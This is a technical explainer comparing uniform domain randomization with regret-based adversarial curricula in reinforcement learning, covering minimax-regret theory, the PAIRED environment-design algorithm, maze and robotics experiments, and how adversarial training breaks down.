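# Adversarially generated training curricula versus uniform randomization

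## Uniform sampling of training environments and what it misses

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, collects reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. In an adversarially generated curriculum, an adversary (usually a search program or a second trained system) picks or builds training situations because the system currently does badly in them. Uniform randomization, mostly called domain randomization in the literature, is older and simpler. It draws situations from a fixed distribution, regardless of how the system is doing. Both methods aim to produce systems that can handle situations nobody anticipated. They differ in how they distribute practice across situations, and this matters most for rare situations, where failures are also easiest to overlook.

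### A maze with 169 tiles

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses a small maze on a grid of 15 by 15 tiles. The outer ring is wall, which leaves 13 × 13 = 169 free tiles. A generator places the agent, then a goal, then up to 50 wall blocks. The agent sees only a 5 by 5 patch of tiles and the direction it is facing, and must find the goal before time runs out.

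A level is one such maze with its walls, start and goal fixed. The level space is the set of all levels the training setup can produce. In this toy example, there are more than $10^{47}$ levels with exactly 50 walls. Any training run visits only a tiny fraction of them, so what the agent learns has to carry over to levels it has never seen. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes.

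A policy's return is the total reward it collects in a level, usually discounted so that later reward counts for less. In this maze, the only reward comes at the goal and equals $1 - 0.9 \cdot M/T$, where $M$ is the step on which the agent arrives and $T$ is the number of steps allowed. With $T = 250$ and no discount, an agent that arrives on step 25 gets a return of 0.91, one that arrives on step 125 gets 0.55, and one that never arrives gets 0.

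Returns are awkward to compare across levels, because 0.55 may be the best possible result in a long maze and a poor one in a short maze. Regret removes that problem. It is the best return achievable in a level minus the return that the policy gets there:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the level, $\pi$ is the policy, and $V$ is the expected return. If the best policy would reach the goal on step 25, the agent that needs 125 steps has a regret of 0.91 − 0.55 = 0.36, and the agent that gets lost has a regret of 0.91. If walls cut off the goal, every policy has a return of 0, so the regret is also 0. Many adversarial methods aim to minimize the largest regret over all levels, an objective called minimax regret.

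Uniform randomization instead trains the policy $\pi$ to increase its average return over a fixed distribution of levels $\Lambda$, $\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda}[V(\pi; \theta)]$. In each round, the training program draws a fresh batch of levels from $\Lambda$, runs the policy in them, and updates it towards higher return. Each level's weight in the average is its probability of being drawn, however badly the policy does in it.

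### Uniform over what?

For their uniform baseline, Dennis and colleagues sampled the coordinates of the agent, the goal and the blocks uniformly at random. Although every position is equally likely, some kinds of maze appear far more often than others. Corridors rarely form because they need many blocks in a line, so the result is nearly always a scatter of loose blocks that an agent can sidestep while heading roughly towards the goal.

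Suppose that 50 of the 169 tiles, chosen at random, become walls. The chance that at least one row or column is all wall except for a single gap is about 1 in 24,000. A proper maze needs several long stretches of wall in positions that fit together, so it is even less likely. These mazes are all in the level space, but uniform sampling hardly ever produces them during training.

*PAIRED* (Jaques and Dennis, 2021) describes an agent that had trained on many random layouts but could not find the goal in Four Rooms, a simple layout of four chambers with gaps between them. The random generator could have produced that layout but was unlikely to, and the agent had not learned to walk around walls. The 2020 experiments fit the same pattern. Agents from uniform training did well when the test levels differed from training only in the number of scattered blocks, but they solved none of their trials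 (ten for each of five training runs) in Labyrinth and Maze, two hand-designed levels with long, winding routes. The difference is large, although it comes from only two levels.

Uniform sampling also depends on the choice of parameters, so a designer who reports "uniform" training has still decided, perhaps without noticing, which levels are common. Drawing 50 block positions uniformly gives a fairly open grid. Tossing a fair coin for each tile would be no less uniform, since it makes every wall layout equally likely, but it would fill about 84 tiles and cut off many goals. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a similar problem with friction, where the sampled pairs of static and dynamic coefficients piled up at the boundary of the feasible region. Drawing the dynamic coefficient first, and then the static one from a range starting at that value, covered the region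 more evenly.

### Why robotics adopted it anyway

Uniform randomization still became the standard method in robotics, for good reasons. Training on physical robots is slow and can be dangerous, so researchers train in simulators, but simulators get friction, lighting and the play in a gear slightly wrong. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) varied a crude simulator so widely that reality might fall somewhere within the variation, rather than trying to make the simulator more accurate.

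Their system was an object detector rather than a reinforcement-learning policy, but the same logic applies. They rendered tabletop scenes with textures chosen uniformly at random, moved the camera within a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box, and added up to ten distractor objects. On 480 real webcam images, the detectors located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, although their training included no real images of the task. A robot using two of the most accurate detectors picked up its target in 38 of 40 attempts.

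Randomization helps only along the dimensions that somebody thought to vary. In the same experiments, when Tobin and colleagues left distractors out of training, the average error on real scenes that contained distractors rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm. Newer versions that widen or narrow the ranges as the policy improves have the same limit, because they adapt only the parameters that the designers selected for randomization (see the survey *Physical AI*, 2026).

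Uniform randomization covers broad, ordinary variation well and with little overhead, since it needs no second trained system and no score for failure. It also has some theoretical support. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and Jin, 2021) proves that a policy trained this way can succeed in the real world under mild conditions, without any real-world training data. Memory is important in the analysis because a policy that remembers its recent history can infer the friction from the first few steps and adjust.

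In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) call domain randomization a dominant strategy for moving from simulation to reality, but they also point to a drawback of training across many simulators. For a finite set of $M$ clearly distinguishable simulators, the known upper bound on the performance gap grows as $M^3 \log(MH)$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, though the actual gap may be much smaller. They propose fitting the distribution to recorded data from the real system. This usefully concentrates training on plausible physics, but the choice of levels still does not depend on where the policy fails.

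The method has since spread beyond robots. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies it to language models that use software tools, replacing sensor noise with noisy text and faulty motors with temporary tool errors.

### How much failure a good average can hide

Suppose that training has brought the average regret over the distribution down to at most $e$. Now pick any group of levels with total probability $p$, for example all mazes with a long corridor. Let $R_G$ be the average regret inside the group and $R_{rest}$ the average regret outside it. Then

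$$p \cdot R_G + (1-p) \cdot R_{rest} \le e$$

Regret is never negative, so dropping the second term cannot break the inequality. What remains is $p \cdot R_G \le e$, or

$$R_G \le e/p$$

If returns lie between 0 and 1, an average regret of at most $e = 0.01$ would look like an excellent training result. For a group that makes up a tenth of the draws, $p = 0.1$ and the average regret inside the group is at most $e/p = 0.1$. This bound is still useful, though ten times weaker than the overall one. For a group with $p = 0.001$, the bound is 10, which excludes nothing because regret cannot exceed 1 in this setting. The policy could fail in every level of that group and add at most 0.001 to the overall average regret, a tenth of $e$.

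When $e/p$ is below 1, it is the tightest bound on the group's regret that the average alone can give. For example, a policy that is perfect on 90% of the draws and has a regret of 0.1 on the other 10% has an average regret of exactly 0.01, so its regret on that 10% equals the bound. If $p$ is no larger than $e$, the policy can fail completely on the group and still have an average regret of $e$.

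Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic in a proof in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They construct a policy that behaves optimally in the common levels and may score as low as 0 in the rare ones. If the rare levels have a total probability of at most $\varepsilon$, the policy's average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. A training process that stops once average return is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal can therefore end with this policy.

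This argument shows that good average performance allows failure on rare levels, not that trained policies actually fail this way. Skills do carry over, and an agent that has learned to get around short walls may manage long ones with no extra practice, in which case the rarity of long walls does no harm. But relying on this is risky. The agent in Four Rooms did not manage it, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues also observed failures on rare levels in policies they trained, where the policy had learned a wrong goal that the common levels could not expose.

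### Levels that never come up

The bound above concerns optimization that stops a little short. There is a separate problem with sampling, and it would remain even if the optimizer were perfect on every level it received. Let some case have a probability of 1 in 10,000, and draw 10,000 levels independently. On average the case comes up once. The probability that it never comes up is

$$(1 - 1/10{,}000)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

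So more than a third of such training runs contain no example of the case. In about 92% of runs it comes up at most twice, and two episodes among 10,000 will often be too few to teach a new skill. Reducing the chance of a complete miss to 5% takes roughly 30,000 draws. Simulated levels take little compute to generate, and long runs can use far more than that, but this only moves the problem to rarer cases. The one-door partition from earlier, for example, comes up in fewer than 1 in 20,000 draws.

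Testing on random levels can miss the same case. An independent test of 10,000 draws also misses it 37% of the time, so in about 14% of projects it would appear in neither training nor testing. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), an early paper on adversarial testing of reinforcement-learning agents, argues more generally that standard evaluation is highly inefficient at finding rare catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety.

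### When uniform training is enough

Under ideal conditions, uniform randomization leads to the same worst-case regret as training against a perfect adversary, so its objective is not wrong in principle. Suppose that the level space is finite, every level has positive probability, a single policy can perform optimally in all of them, and optimization is exact. Training then achieves an average regret of 0. Because regret is never negative, the policy must have zero regret in every level, however rare. In terms of the bound, $e = 0$, so $e/p = 0$ for every group.

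The condition about a single policy is easy to meet when the policy can observe the whole level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show this by combining the best behaviour for each level into one policy that checks which level it is in. An agent with a 5 by 5 view may not be able to do this, since two mazes can look the same when it has to choose a turn.

Dennis and colleagues concede that automatic environment design may be unnecessary when the designer has an accurate model of the test environment, as in many games, or can easily list all the important cases.

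The case for targeting is therefore about efficiency when samples are limited and optimization is approximate, which is true of every real training run. But the adversary is also constrained, because it has to find the levels the agent handles badly in a space too large to search, and recognize them without knowing the best achievable return. Training more on rare levels also leaves less training for common ones. These limits leave open whether choosing levels by failure improves the worst case, and under what conditions.

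## Why the adversary maximizes regret instead of difficulty

An adversary that picks levels where the policy does badly needs a way to measure how badly it does. Low return is the obvious measure, and early adversarial methods used it, but the levels with the lowest returns include unsolvable ones, which teach an agent nothing. Regret mostly avoids this problem. The argument for using it comes from decision theory of around 1950, which also helps to show what low regret does not guarantee.

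### Three rules for choosing without probabilities

In a decision under ignorance, the person choosing knows the possible states of the world and the outcome of each action in each state, but has no probabilities for the states. In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) studied several competing rules for such decisions by examining the axioms behind them.

Training for unknown conditions has the same structure. Policies correspond to actions and levels to states, and nobody knows how often each level will come up after training. Dennis and colleagues match three classical rules to three ways of choosing training levels.

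| Rule | Policy it selects | Matching choice of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient reason (Laplace) | Highest average return, with equal weight on every level | Uniform randomization |
| Maximin (Wald) | Highest return in the policy's own worst level | An adversary that minimizes return |
| Minimax regret (Savage) | Smallest maximum regret | An adversary that maximizes regret |

Papers on reinforcement learning often call return-minimizing training simply "minimax". It corresponds to Wald's rule, not to minimax regret.

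The match goes beyond these three rules. Dennis and colleagues prove, for finite problems, that almost any sensible ranking of deterministic policies is equivalent to ranking them by expected return under some distribution of levels that depends on the policy. A sensible ranking only has to place one policy below another if its best result is worse than the other's worst, and rank two policies equally if both are certain to get the same result. So whoever decides how an adversary scores levels also decides, in effect, what counts as a good policy.

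### An adversary that minimizes return

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained simulated robots against a second policy, the adversary, that pushed them off balance. They reasoned that an error in a simulator, such as the wrong friction, acts on the robot like an extra force, so a robot that withstands hostile forces should also withstand simulator errors. On a one-legged hopper, for example, the adversary applied a force to the foot. The adversary's reward at each step was the negative of the robot's reward. Each policy learned in turn while the other stayed fixed.

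The method helped on two of five tasks. The best policy scored 5,444 on average for a running robot called HalfCheetah, against 5,093 for ordinary training, and 5,854 for a two-legged walker, against 5,418. Scores on the other three tasks were almost the same. The adversarially trained policies also performed better when Pinto and colleagues changed the robot's mass or the friction at test time. However, the ordinary training included no disturbances, so these results cannot show whether adversarial forces work better than random ones.

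Pinto and colleagues also had to limit the adversary's force, because very large forces made learning unstable and an "unreasonably strong adversary" can always stop the robot from succeeding. The limit keeps the task solvable, but someone has to know how much force to allow.

Dennis and colleagues tried a looser limit on the adversary in a modified hopper task. The adversary could at first apply torques of up to a tenth of the robot's strength, and this limit rose to the robot's full strength over 300 training iterations. The return-minimizing adversary could then make the task impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero for the rest of training. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports poor safety and efficiency from several adversarial setups, probably because the adversary became too strong for the driving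 policy to recover. The setup that did well included a cooperative term in the reward. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022), Huang, Xu and colleagues also warn that the zero-sum approach can make agents overly conservative and training unstable, and they aim for environments that are "challenging yet solvable".

An adversary rewarded for minimizing the agent's return can do so by making a maze unsolvable. A goal in the corner has only two free neighbouring tiles, so two of the 50 available blocks are enough to seal it off. The return is then 0, the lowest possible. A solvable maze in which the agent gets lost also has a return of 0, so the adversary's objective initially scores the two mazes equally. As the agent learns to solve the solvable maze, its return there rises. In the sealed maze, the return stays at 0 whatever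 the agent does, so the training update has no behaviour to reinforce. The adversary therefore gains more from generating levels that teach the agent nothing as the agent improves.

The agents that Dennis and colleagues trained this way solved 10% of their trials in Labyrinth and none in Maze. They also did significantly worse than agents trained with uniform randomization on layouts of 50 scattered blocks, which should have been easy.

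Regret ranks the same mazes differently. The table uses the maze reward from before, with 250 steps allowed and no discount.

| Level | Best return | Policy's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal sealed off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25-step route, agent gets lost | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 125-step route, agent gets lost | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 25-step route, agent takes 30 steps | 0.91 | 0.892 | 0.018 |

A return-minimizing adversary gets the same reward for each of the first three levels. A regret-maximizing adversary gets nothing for the sealed maze, almost nothing for the maze that the agent has nearly mastered, and more for the short route than for the long one. Dennis and colleagues point out that when the agent's reward includes a bonus for speed, regret can be highest on the easiest level that the policy still fails, rather than on the hardest level.

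### Two tables that separate the rules

An appendix to the same paper contains two payoff tables, each designed to make one of the rival rules fail. Returns from 75 to 100 count as success and returns from −1 to 0 as failure. In the first table, success is impossible in Level 2.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Average return | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
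| Policy B | 100 | −1 | 49.5 | −1 | 1 |

Maximin selects policy A, which never succeeds, because its worst return is 0 and policy B's is −1. This choice avoids losing one point in Level 2, where success is impossible, but forgoes 100 points in Level 1, where success is possible. Minimax regret selects policy B. The best possible return in Level 2 is 0, so policy B's regret there is 1, while policy A's regret in Level 1 is 100. Weighting the levels equally also favours policy B.

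Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, address the general form of this complaint, that maximin concentrates on the worst state however low its payoffs are. They show that the usual axioms single out maximin only if the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap. If the returns in the table above are the only possible ones, no return in Level 2 exceeds the worst return in Level 1, and the axioms allow either policy to rank first. The formal case for maximin therefore fails for hopeless levels, where maximin does the most damage in training. But the axioms for minimax regret also need overlapping ranges, so this result does not favour regret.

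In the second table, a safe policy competes with five risky ones.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| Risky 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Risky 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Risky 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Risky 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
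| Risky 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

With equal weights, each risky policy has a higher average return than the safe policy, 80 against 75, although it fails completely in one level. Minimax regret selects the safe policy because its maximum regret is 25, against 100 for each risky policy. Maximin also selects the safe policy, since its worst return is 75.

Changing the weights does not help. Suppose level $i$ has probability $w_i$. The risky policy that fails on that level has an expected return of $100(1-w_i)$. Averaged over the five risky policies, this is always 80, because the $w_i$ add up to 1. At least one risky policy therefore scores 80 or more, while the safe policy always scores 75. So whatever distribution a designer fixes in advance, an optimizer that picks the policy with the best average return will never pick the safe policy, even though it is the one that always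 succeeds.

Regret also has a weakness, which is that its ranking of two policies can depend on which other policies are available. Puppe and Schlag give an example with two options, one that pays 0 in the first state and 20 in the second, and another that pays 1 and 10. Their largest regrets are 1 and 10, so minimax regret prefers the first option. If a third option that pays 25 and 0 becomes available, the best payoff in the first state rises to 25. The largest regrets of the original options become 25 and 24, so the preference between them reverses even though their payoffs haven't changed. Minimax regret ranks the third option first, but adding it still changes how the other two compare. Under maximin, adding an option never reverses the ranking of the others. In training, a level's regret score therefore depends on which policies are considered when calculating the best achievable return.

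### Success wherever success is possible

Dennis and colleagues turn the lesson of the tables into a theorem, which needs three conditions:

- Every achievable return is either a success, between $S_{min}$ and $S_{max}$, or a failure, between $F_{min}$ and $F_{max}$, and every success is better than every failure.
- The gap between the two ranges, $C = S_{min} - F_{max}$, is larger than the width of either range.
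- Some policy succeeds in every level where any policy can.

Minimax regret then selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible.

The proof first shows that the policy supplied by the third condition has a maximum regret below $C$. In a solvable level, both its return and the best possible return are successes, so its regret is at most $S_{max} - S_{min}$, which is less than $C$. In an unsolvable level, both returns are failures, so its regret is at most $F_{max} - F_{min}$, which is also less than $C$. Any policy that fails in a solvable level gets at most $F_{max}$ where at least $S_{min}$ was possible, so its regret there is at least $C$ and it cannot minimize the maximum regret.

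Both payoff tables meet the conditions because the gap is 75 and the ranges have widths of 25 and 1. The paper's maze reward doesn't meet them because its successes range from 0.1 to almost 1, a width of almost 0.9, while the gap between a failure and the lowest success is only 0.1.

When the reward penalizes slow solutions, minimax regret can select a policy that fails in one maze over a policy that solves every maze. Suppose a short maze has a 25-step route and a best return of 0.91, and a long maze has a 225-step route and a best return of 0.19. The first policy is optimal in the short maze but gives up in the long one, so its largest regret is 0.19. The second policy is optimal in the long maze but takes 125 steps in the short one, so its largest regret is 0.91 − 0.55 = 0.36. Minimax regret therefore selects the first policy, because being slow in an easy maze can produce more regret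 than failing in a hard one. This could not happen if the coefficient of the speed penalty were 0.5 or less instead of 0.9.

### A random mix with less regret and more failures

The theorem also depends on comparing deterministic policies. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, uses the second payoff table again but allows random mixes.

Suppose that an agent picks one of the five risky policies at random at the start of each episode, with equal probability. Whatever the level, four of the five score 100 there and one scores 0. The expected return is therefore

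$$\tfrac{4}{5} \cdot 100 + \tfrac{1}{5} \cdot 0 = 80$$

in every level, and the expected regret is 100 − 80 = 20. This beats the safe policy's 25, so minimax regret prefers the mix. But the mix fails one time in five, in every level, while the safe policy never fails.

No mix of policies can guarantee an expected regret below 20, because if the adversary draws the five levels with equal probability, each risky policy has an expected regret of 20 and the safe policy has 25. Giving the safe policy any weight raises the average above 20, and unequal weights on the risky policies push the regret in some level above 20. So only the even mix of risky policies minimizes the largest expected regret.

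This does not contradict the theorem, because random mixes violate its first condition. They allow expected returns to take any value from 0 to 100, which leaves no gap between success and failure. An expected return of 80 lies within the range of successes, although no single episode scores 80.

Randomizing between choices is also normal in this field. Puppe and Schlag define both maximin and minimax regret for mixed choices, and *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy as a rule that assigns probabilities to actions.

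How often a policy can fail under a given limit on expected regret depends on how much each failure reduces return. In the payoff table, a failure reduces return by 100, so a limit of 20 allows at most one failure in five attempts. In the 225-step maze, a failure reduces return by only 0.19, so a limit of 0.2 would allow the agent to fail every time. Someone who mainly wants to avoid failures has to build that preference into the reward.

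### A ceiling on regret in every level

The reason to train against an adversary is that the contest can lead to the kind of policy argued for above. The contest is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The agent chooses a policy $\pi$, possibly a random mix of policies, and the adversary chooses a distribution $\Lambda$ over levels. The adversary's payoff is the expected regret, and the agent's payoff is the negative of that.

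An equilibrium is a pair $(\pi^*, \Lambda^*)$ in which neither player can do better by changing alone. A 1950 theorem by John Nash guarantees at least one equilibrium if there are finitely many deterministic policies and levels. Let $r^*$ be the expected regret at equilibrium.

Since the adversary cannot gain by switching to any single level, no level can have a regret above $r^*$:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi^*, \theta) \le r^* \quad \text{for every level } \theta$$

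This includes levels that the adversary never plays at equilibrium, because it could have switched to them too. The agent cannot gain by switching either, so every other policy $\pi$ has an average regret of at least $r^*$ on the adversary's distribution. The largest regret is never smaller than the average, which gives

$$\max_\theta \text{Regret}(\pi, \theta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda^*}[\text{Regret}(\pi, \theta)] \ge r^*$$

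So the regret of $\pi^*$ is at most $r^*$ in every level of the level space, and no policy has a lower maximum regret. In the second payoff table, $r^*$ is 20.

Unlike the $e/p$ bound for uniform randomization, this ceiling does not weaken as levels get rarer. This is the main theoretical reason to expect better worst-case performance from training with an adversary than from random sampling.

The ceiling applies to regret, however, not return. Agents Lab's *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* describes the minimax-regret policy as the one with the best possible worst-case performance, which is correct only if "performance" means regret. In the first payoff table, policy B has a lower worst-case return than policy A but is still the minimax-regret choice.

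The same table shows that maximizing regret does not always keep the adversary away from unsolvable levels. When both sides can randomize, the agent plays policy B with probability 100/101 at equilibrium, and the adversary chooses the unsolvable Level 2 with the same probability. Policy B scores one point less there than policy A would, so the regret is small but not zero. An unsolvable level has zero regret only when no other policy could do better there, as in a sealed maze where every policy returns 0. The agent still succeeds in Level 1 about 99% of the time, whereas a return-minimizing adversary would have left it with policy A and no successes.

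The ceiling holds only at an equilibrium, which real training may not reach, and only for levels the setup can produce. The best achievable return is also unknown, so PAIRED, the algorithm Dennis and colleagues built on this theory, uses a second agent's return instead.

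## PAIRED: an adversary that learns to build environments

PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) trains three neural networks at once. The protagonist is the agent the designers want to improve. The antagonist is a second agent that plays the same levels, and its return serves as an estimate of the best achievable return. The adversary builds the levels, and its reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. It gets no reward for a maze with a sealed-off goal, because neither agent can reach the goal.

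### One training step

In Dennis and colleagues' maze experiments, the adversary builds each maze in 52 moves, choosing one tile per move. It places the agent first, then the goal, and uses the remaining 50 moves for wall blocks. A move onto an occupied tile has no effect, so a maze can have fewer than 50 blocks. Before each move, the adversary's network receives the grid so far, the move number, and a list of 50 random numbers that changes with each maze so that the same network can build different ones. Its only information about the two agents' abilities comes through its reward.

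Both agents then play the finished maze several times. The regret estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's mean return:

$$\widehat{\text{Regret}} = \max_i U(\tau^A_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} U(\tau^P_j)$$

$\tau^A_i$ and $\tau^P_j$ are single episodes by the antagonist and the protagonist, $U$ is the return of an episode, and $n$ is the number of episodes the protagonist plays. The table shows examples for three mazes, with invented returns, four episodes per agent, and the same maze reward as before.

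| Maze | Antagonist's returns | Protagonist's returns | Regret estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 25-step route | 0.91, 0.892, 0.82, 0 | 0.82, 0, 0, 0 | 0.91 − 0.205 = 0.705 |
| Hard, 150-step route | 0.37, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.37 |
| Unsolvable | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

In the hard maze, the antagonist reached the goal once, on step 175. The shortest route would have earned 0.46, so the true regret is 0.46 and the estimate is 0.09 too low. In mazes like these, where only the agents' choices are random, the estimate can't exceed the true regret on average, because no antagonist episode can beat the best achievable return. The estimate can be far too low if the antagonist is weak.

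Using the antagonist's best return matters most in hard mazes. The hard maze would have scored only 0.09 with the mean return, because the antagonist failed three of its four attempts. Dennis and colleagues found that taking the maximum reduced noise and rewarded the adversary more accurately for difficult but solvable mazes.

All three networks then learn from the result. The adversary's update makes moves more likely if they led to a higher reward than expected. If the expected reward is the average of the three estimates, about 0.36, the moves that built the easy maze become more likely and those that built the unsolvable maze become less likely. The likelihood of the moves that built the hard maze hardly changes.

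In the basic algorithm, the antagonist's reward is the regret estimate and the protagonist's reward is the negative of that estimate. Each agent's return minus the other's best return is usually negative, so giving it as a reward at the end of an episode would punish an agent for reaching the goal. In practice, Dennis and colleagues spread the comparison over the episode as a small penalty at every step. Agents trained on the ordinary maze reward learned to solve longer mazes, perhaps because regret is noisy, but the test results below come from agents trained on regret.

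### How a reward for speed produces a curriculum

Suppose that the protagonist always fails in a maze and the antagonist takes the shortest route, which has $L$ steps. The regret estimate is then the antagonist's return:

$$1 - 0.9 \cdot \frac{L}{250} = 1 - 0.0036\,L$$

Each extra step on the route costs the adversary 0.0036, so the most profitable maze is the easiest one that the protagonist still fails.

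If the protagonist reliably solves mazes with routes of up to 40 steps, regret in those mazes is close to 0. The adversary's reward is 0.85 for a 41-step maze that the protagonist fails, but at most 0.46 for a 150-step maze. The adversary therefore tends to build mazes with routes just over 40 steps. As the protagonist learns to solve these, regret in them falls, and mazes with slightly longer routes then have the highest regret. The curriculum gets harder as the protagonist improves, without a preset schedule.

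If every success earned a reward of 1 regardless of speed, the 41-step and 150-step mazes would produce the same regret whenever the antagonist solved them. The adversary might still favour easier mazes early on, because the antagonist would solve them more often, but this would fade as the antagonist improved.

The argument holds only if the antagonist can solve mazes that the protagonist can't, and if the protagonist learns from the mazes it fails. The two agents have the same design and train on the same mazes, so only chance differences in their starting weights and exploration put one ahead.

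### Failures that both agents share

The previous section's ceiling on regret assumed an adversary with access to the true regret. Dennis and colleagues prove a version for PAIRED (their Theorem 2). The protagonist's policy is a minimax-regret policy if the three players are at an equilibrium and the adversary and antagonist jointly best-respond to the protagonist, meaning that they could not increase regret even by changing the level and the antagonist's policy together.

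The proof treats the adversary and the antagonist as one player that chooses both a level and a policy to compare with the protagonist's. This makes the contest a two-player zero-sum game again. The combined player's best choice is the level with the highest regret and a policy that is optimal on that level, so the estimated regret equals the true maximum regret.

The joint condition is necessary because an equilibrium rules out only improvements that one player can make alone. The following example, which is not in the paper, has two mazes.

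| | Open maze | Walled maze |
|---|---|---|
| Best return | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Antagonist's return | 0.91 | 0 |
| Protagonist's return | 0.91 | 0 |

Suppose the adversary always builds the open maze, which both agents already play perfectly. Neither agent can gain by changing its policy, and learning to handle walls would not help the antagonist because the adversary never builds any. If only the adversary changed, switching to the walled maze, both agents would fail and the regret estimate would still be 0. No player can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if the adversary built the walled maze and the antagonist learned to solve it, the estimate would rise to 0.55.

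For equilibria without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level (Theorem 10). The protagonist could always copy the antagonist and bring the regret estimate to 0, so at equilibrium the estimate is at most 0. The adversary cannot raise it by choosing another level, so it is at most 0 in every level. The example meets this guarantee even though the protagonist fails in the walled maze, because the antagonist fails there too.

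*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes what looks like this problem in mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random layouts, the agent can walk around the door without using the key. PAIRED's protagonist did extremely poorly in test mazes where it had to use the key. According to Mead and colleagues, the antagonist, having trained on the same levels, had not learned to use the key either. Mazes that required the key therefore produced no regret, and the adversary was not rewarded for building them.

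In 2020, Dennis and colleagues had worried that the antagonist might stall, and tried two remedies. One compared the best agent in a population with the population's average. The other used two agents and treated whichever did better in a level as the antagonist. Both versions transferred to new mazes better than uniform randomization or a return-minimizing adversary, but worse than the original PAIRED. They suspect that the adversary and antagonist can no longer coordinate when the agent acting as antagonist keeps changing, which would fit Theorem 2.

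### The first results, in 2020

The original experiments compared PAIRED with uniform randomization and with a return-minimizing adversary, which used the same setup without the antagonist. Another baseline approximated POET, an earlier method that generates terrain for a two-legged walker, by drawing return-minimizing adversaries and agents from small populations.

The expected curriculum did appear. PAIRED's mazes began with short routes and few blocks and became more complex during training, and its agents learned to solve longer mazes than those trained with the other methods. The table adds PAIRED's success rates in Labyrinth and Maze to those of the other two methods:

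| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Return-minimizing adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Uniform randomization | 0% | 0% |

Dennis and colleagues report a single success rate of 0% for uniform randomization, apparently covering both mazes. PAIRED agents solved Labyrinth in 20 of 50 trials and Maze in 9. But the 50 trials came from five training runs, and repeated trials of the same agent are not independent evidence about the method. A 10% success rate in Labyrinth, for example, could come from one agent that succeeded in half its trials. Dennis and colleagues had also chosen the training settings with the help of a different labyrinth and a different maze. The comparison between methods is still fair, but the test mazes were less new than "zero-shot transfer" implies.

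In the hopper experiment, the return-minimizing adversary eventually made the task impossible. PAIRED's adversary chose its torques without information about what the robot was doing, and both agents faced the same torques. Like the return-minimizing adversary, it lowered the protagonist's reward, but it gained nothing from torques that also defeated the antagonist, and the task remained solvable. The resulting policies coped better with changes in mass and friction. However, no agent trained with random torques, so this experiment doesn't compare targeting with uniform randomization.

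### How training breaks down

In later tests, PAIRED performed worse than replay methods, which collect random levels and repeat those with high estimated regret. Replay methods became the standard. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied why PAIRED struggled in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*.

Part of the problem is that the adversary receives only one reward for a whole maze. Suppose a maze has high regret because one block closes a shortcut. The same reward reinforces all 52 moves, including those that put blocks in corners where neither agent went. The adversary needs many mazes to learn which moves mattered. Meanwhile, both agents keep learning, so a maze that once earned a high reward may later earn almost nothing.

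An adversary also has to start by building some solvable mazes, or it gets no useful reward. Dennis and colleagues tried a second design that went through the grid tile by tile, placing the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing on each. Its agents solved routes of about 2 steps on average, compared with about 15 for the 52-move design. This is probably because an untrained adversary of this kind mostly builds impossible mazes, where regret is 0.

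Under these conditions the adversary often settles on a narrow set of levels. Mediratta and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the adversary's policy, which is high when the policy spreads its choices over many actions and low when it nearly always picks the same ones. For PAIRED's adversary, entropy fell sharply during training. In one setup with up to 60 blocks, its mazes became emptier over time, the opposite of the intended curriculum.

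A different failure appeared in CarRacing, a driving game in which the adversary draws a track by placing 12 control points. Early in training, the adversary found tracks that the antagonist drove well and the protagonist drove badly, and the protagonist never caught up. The tracks became much simpler after about 2 million training steps, but after 5 million the protagonist still could not drive simple round tracks that the antagonist drove easily.

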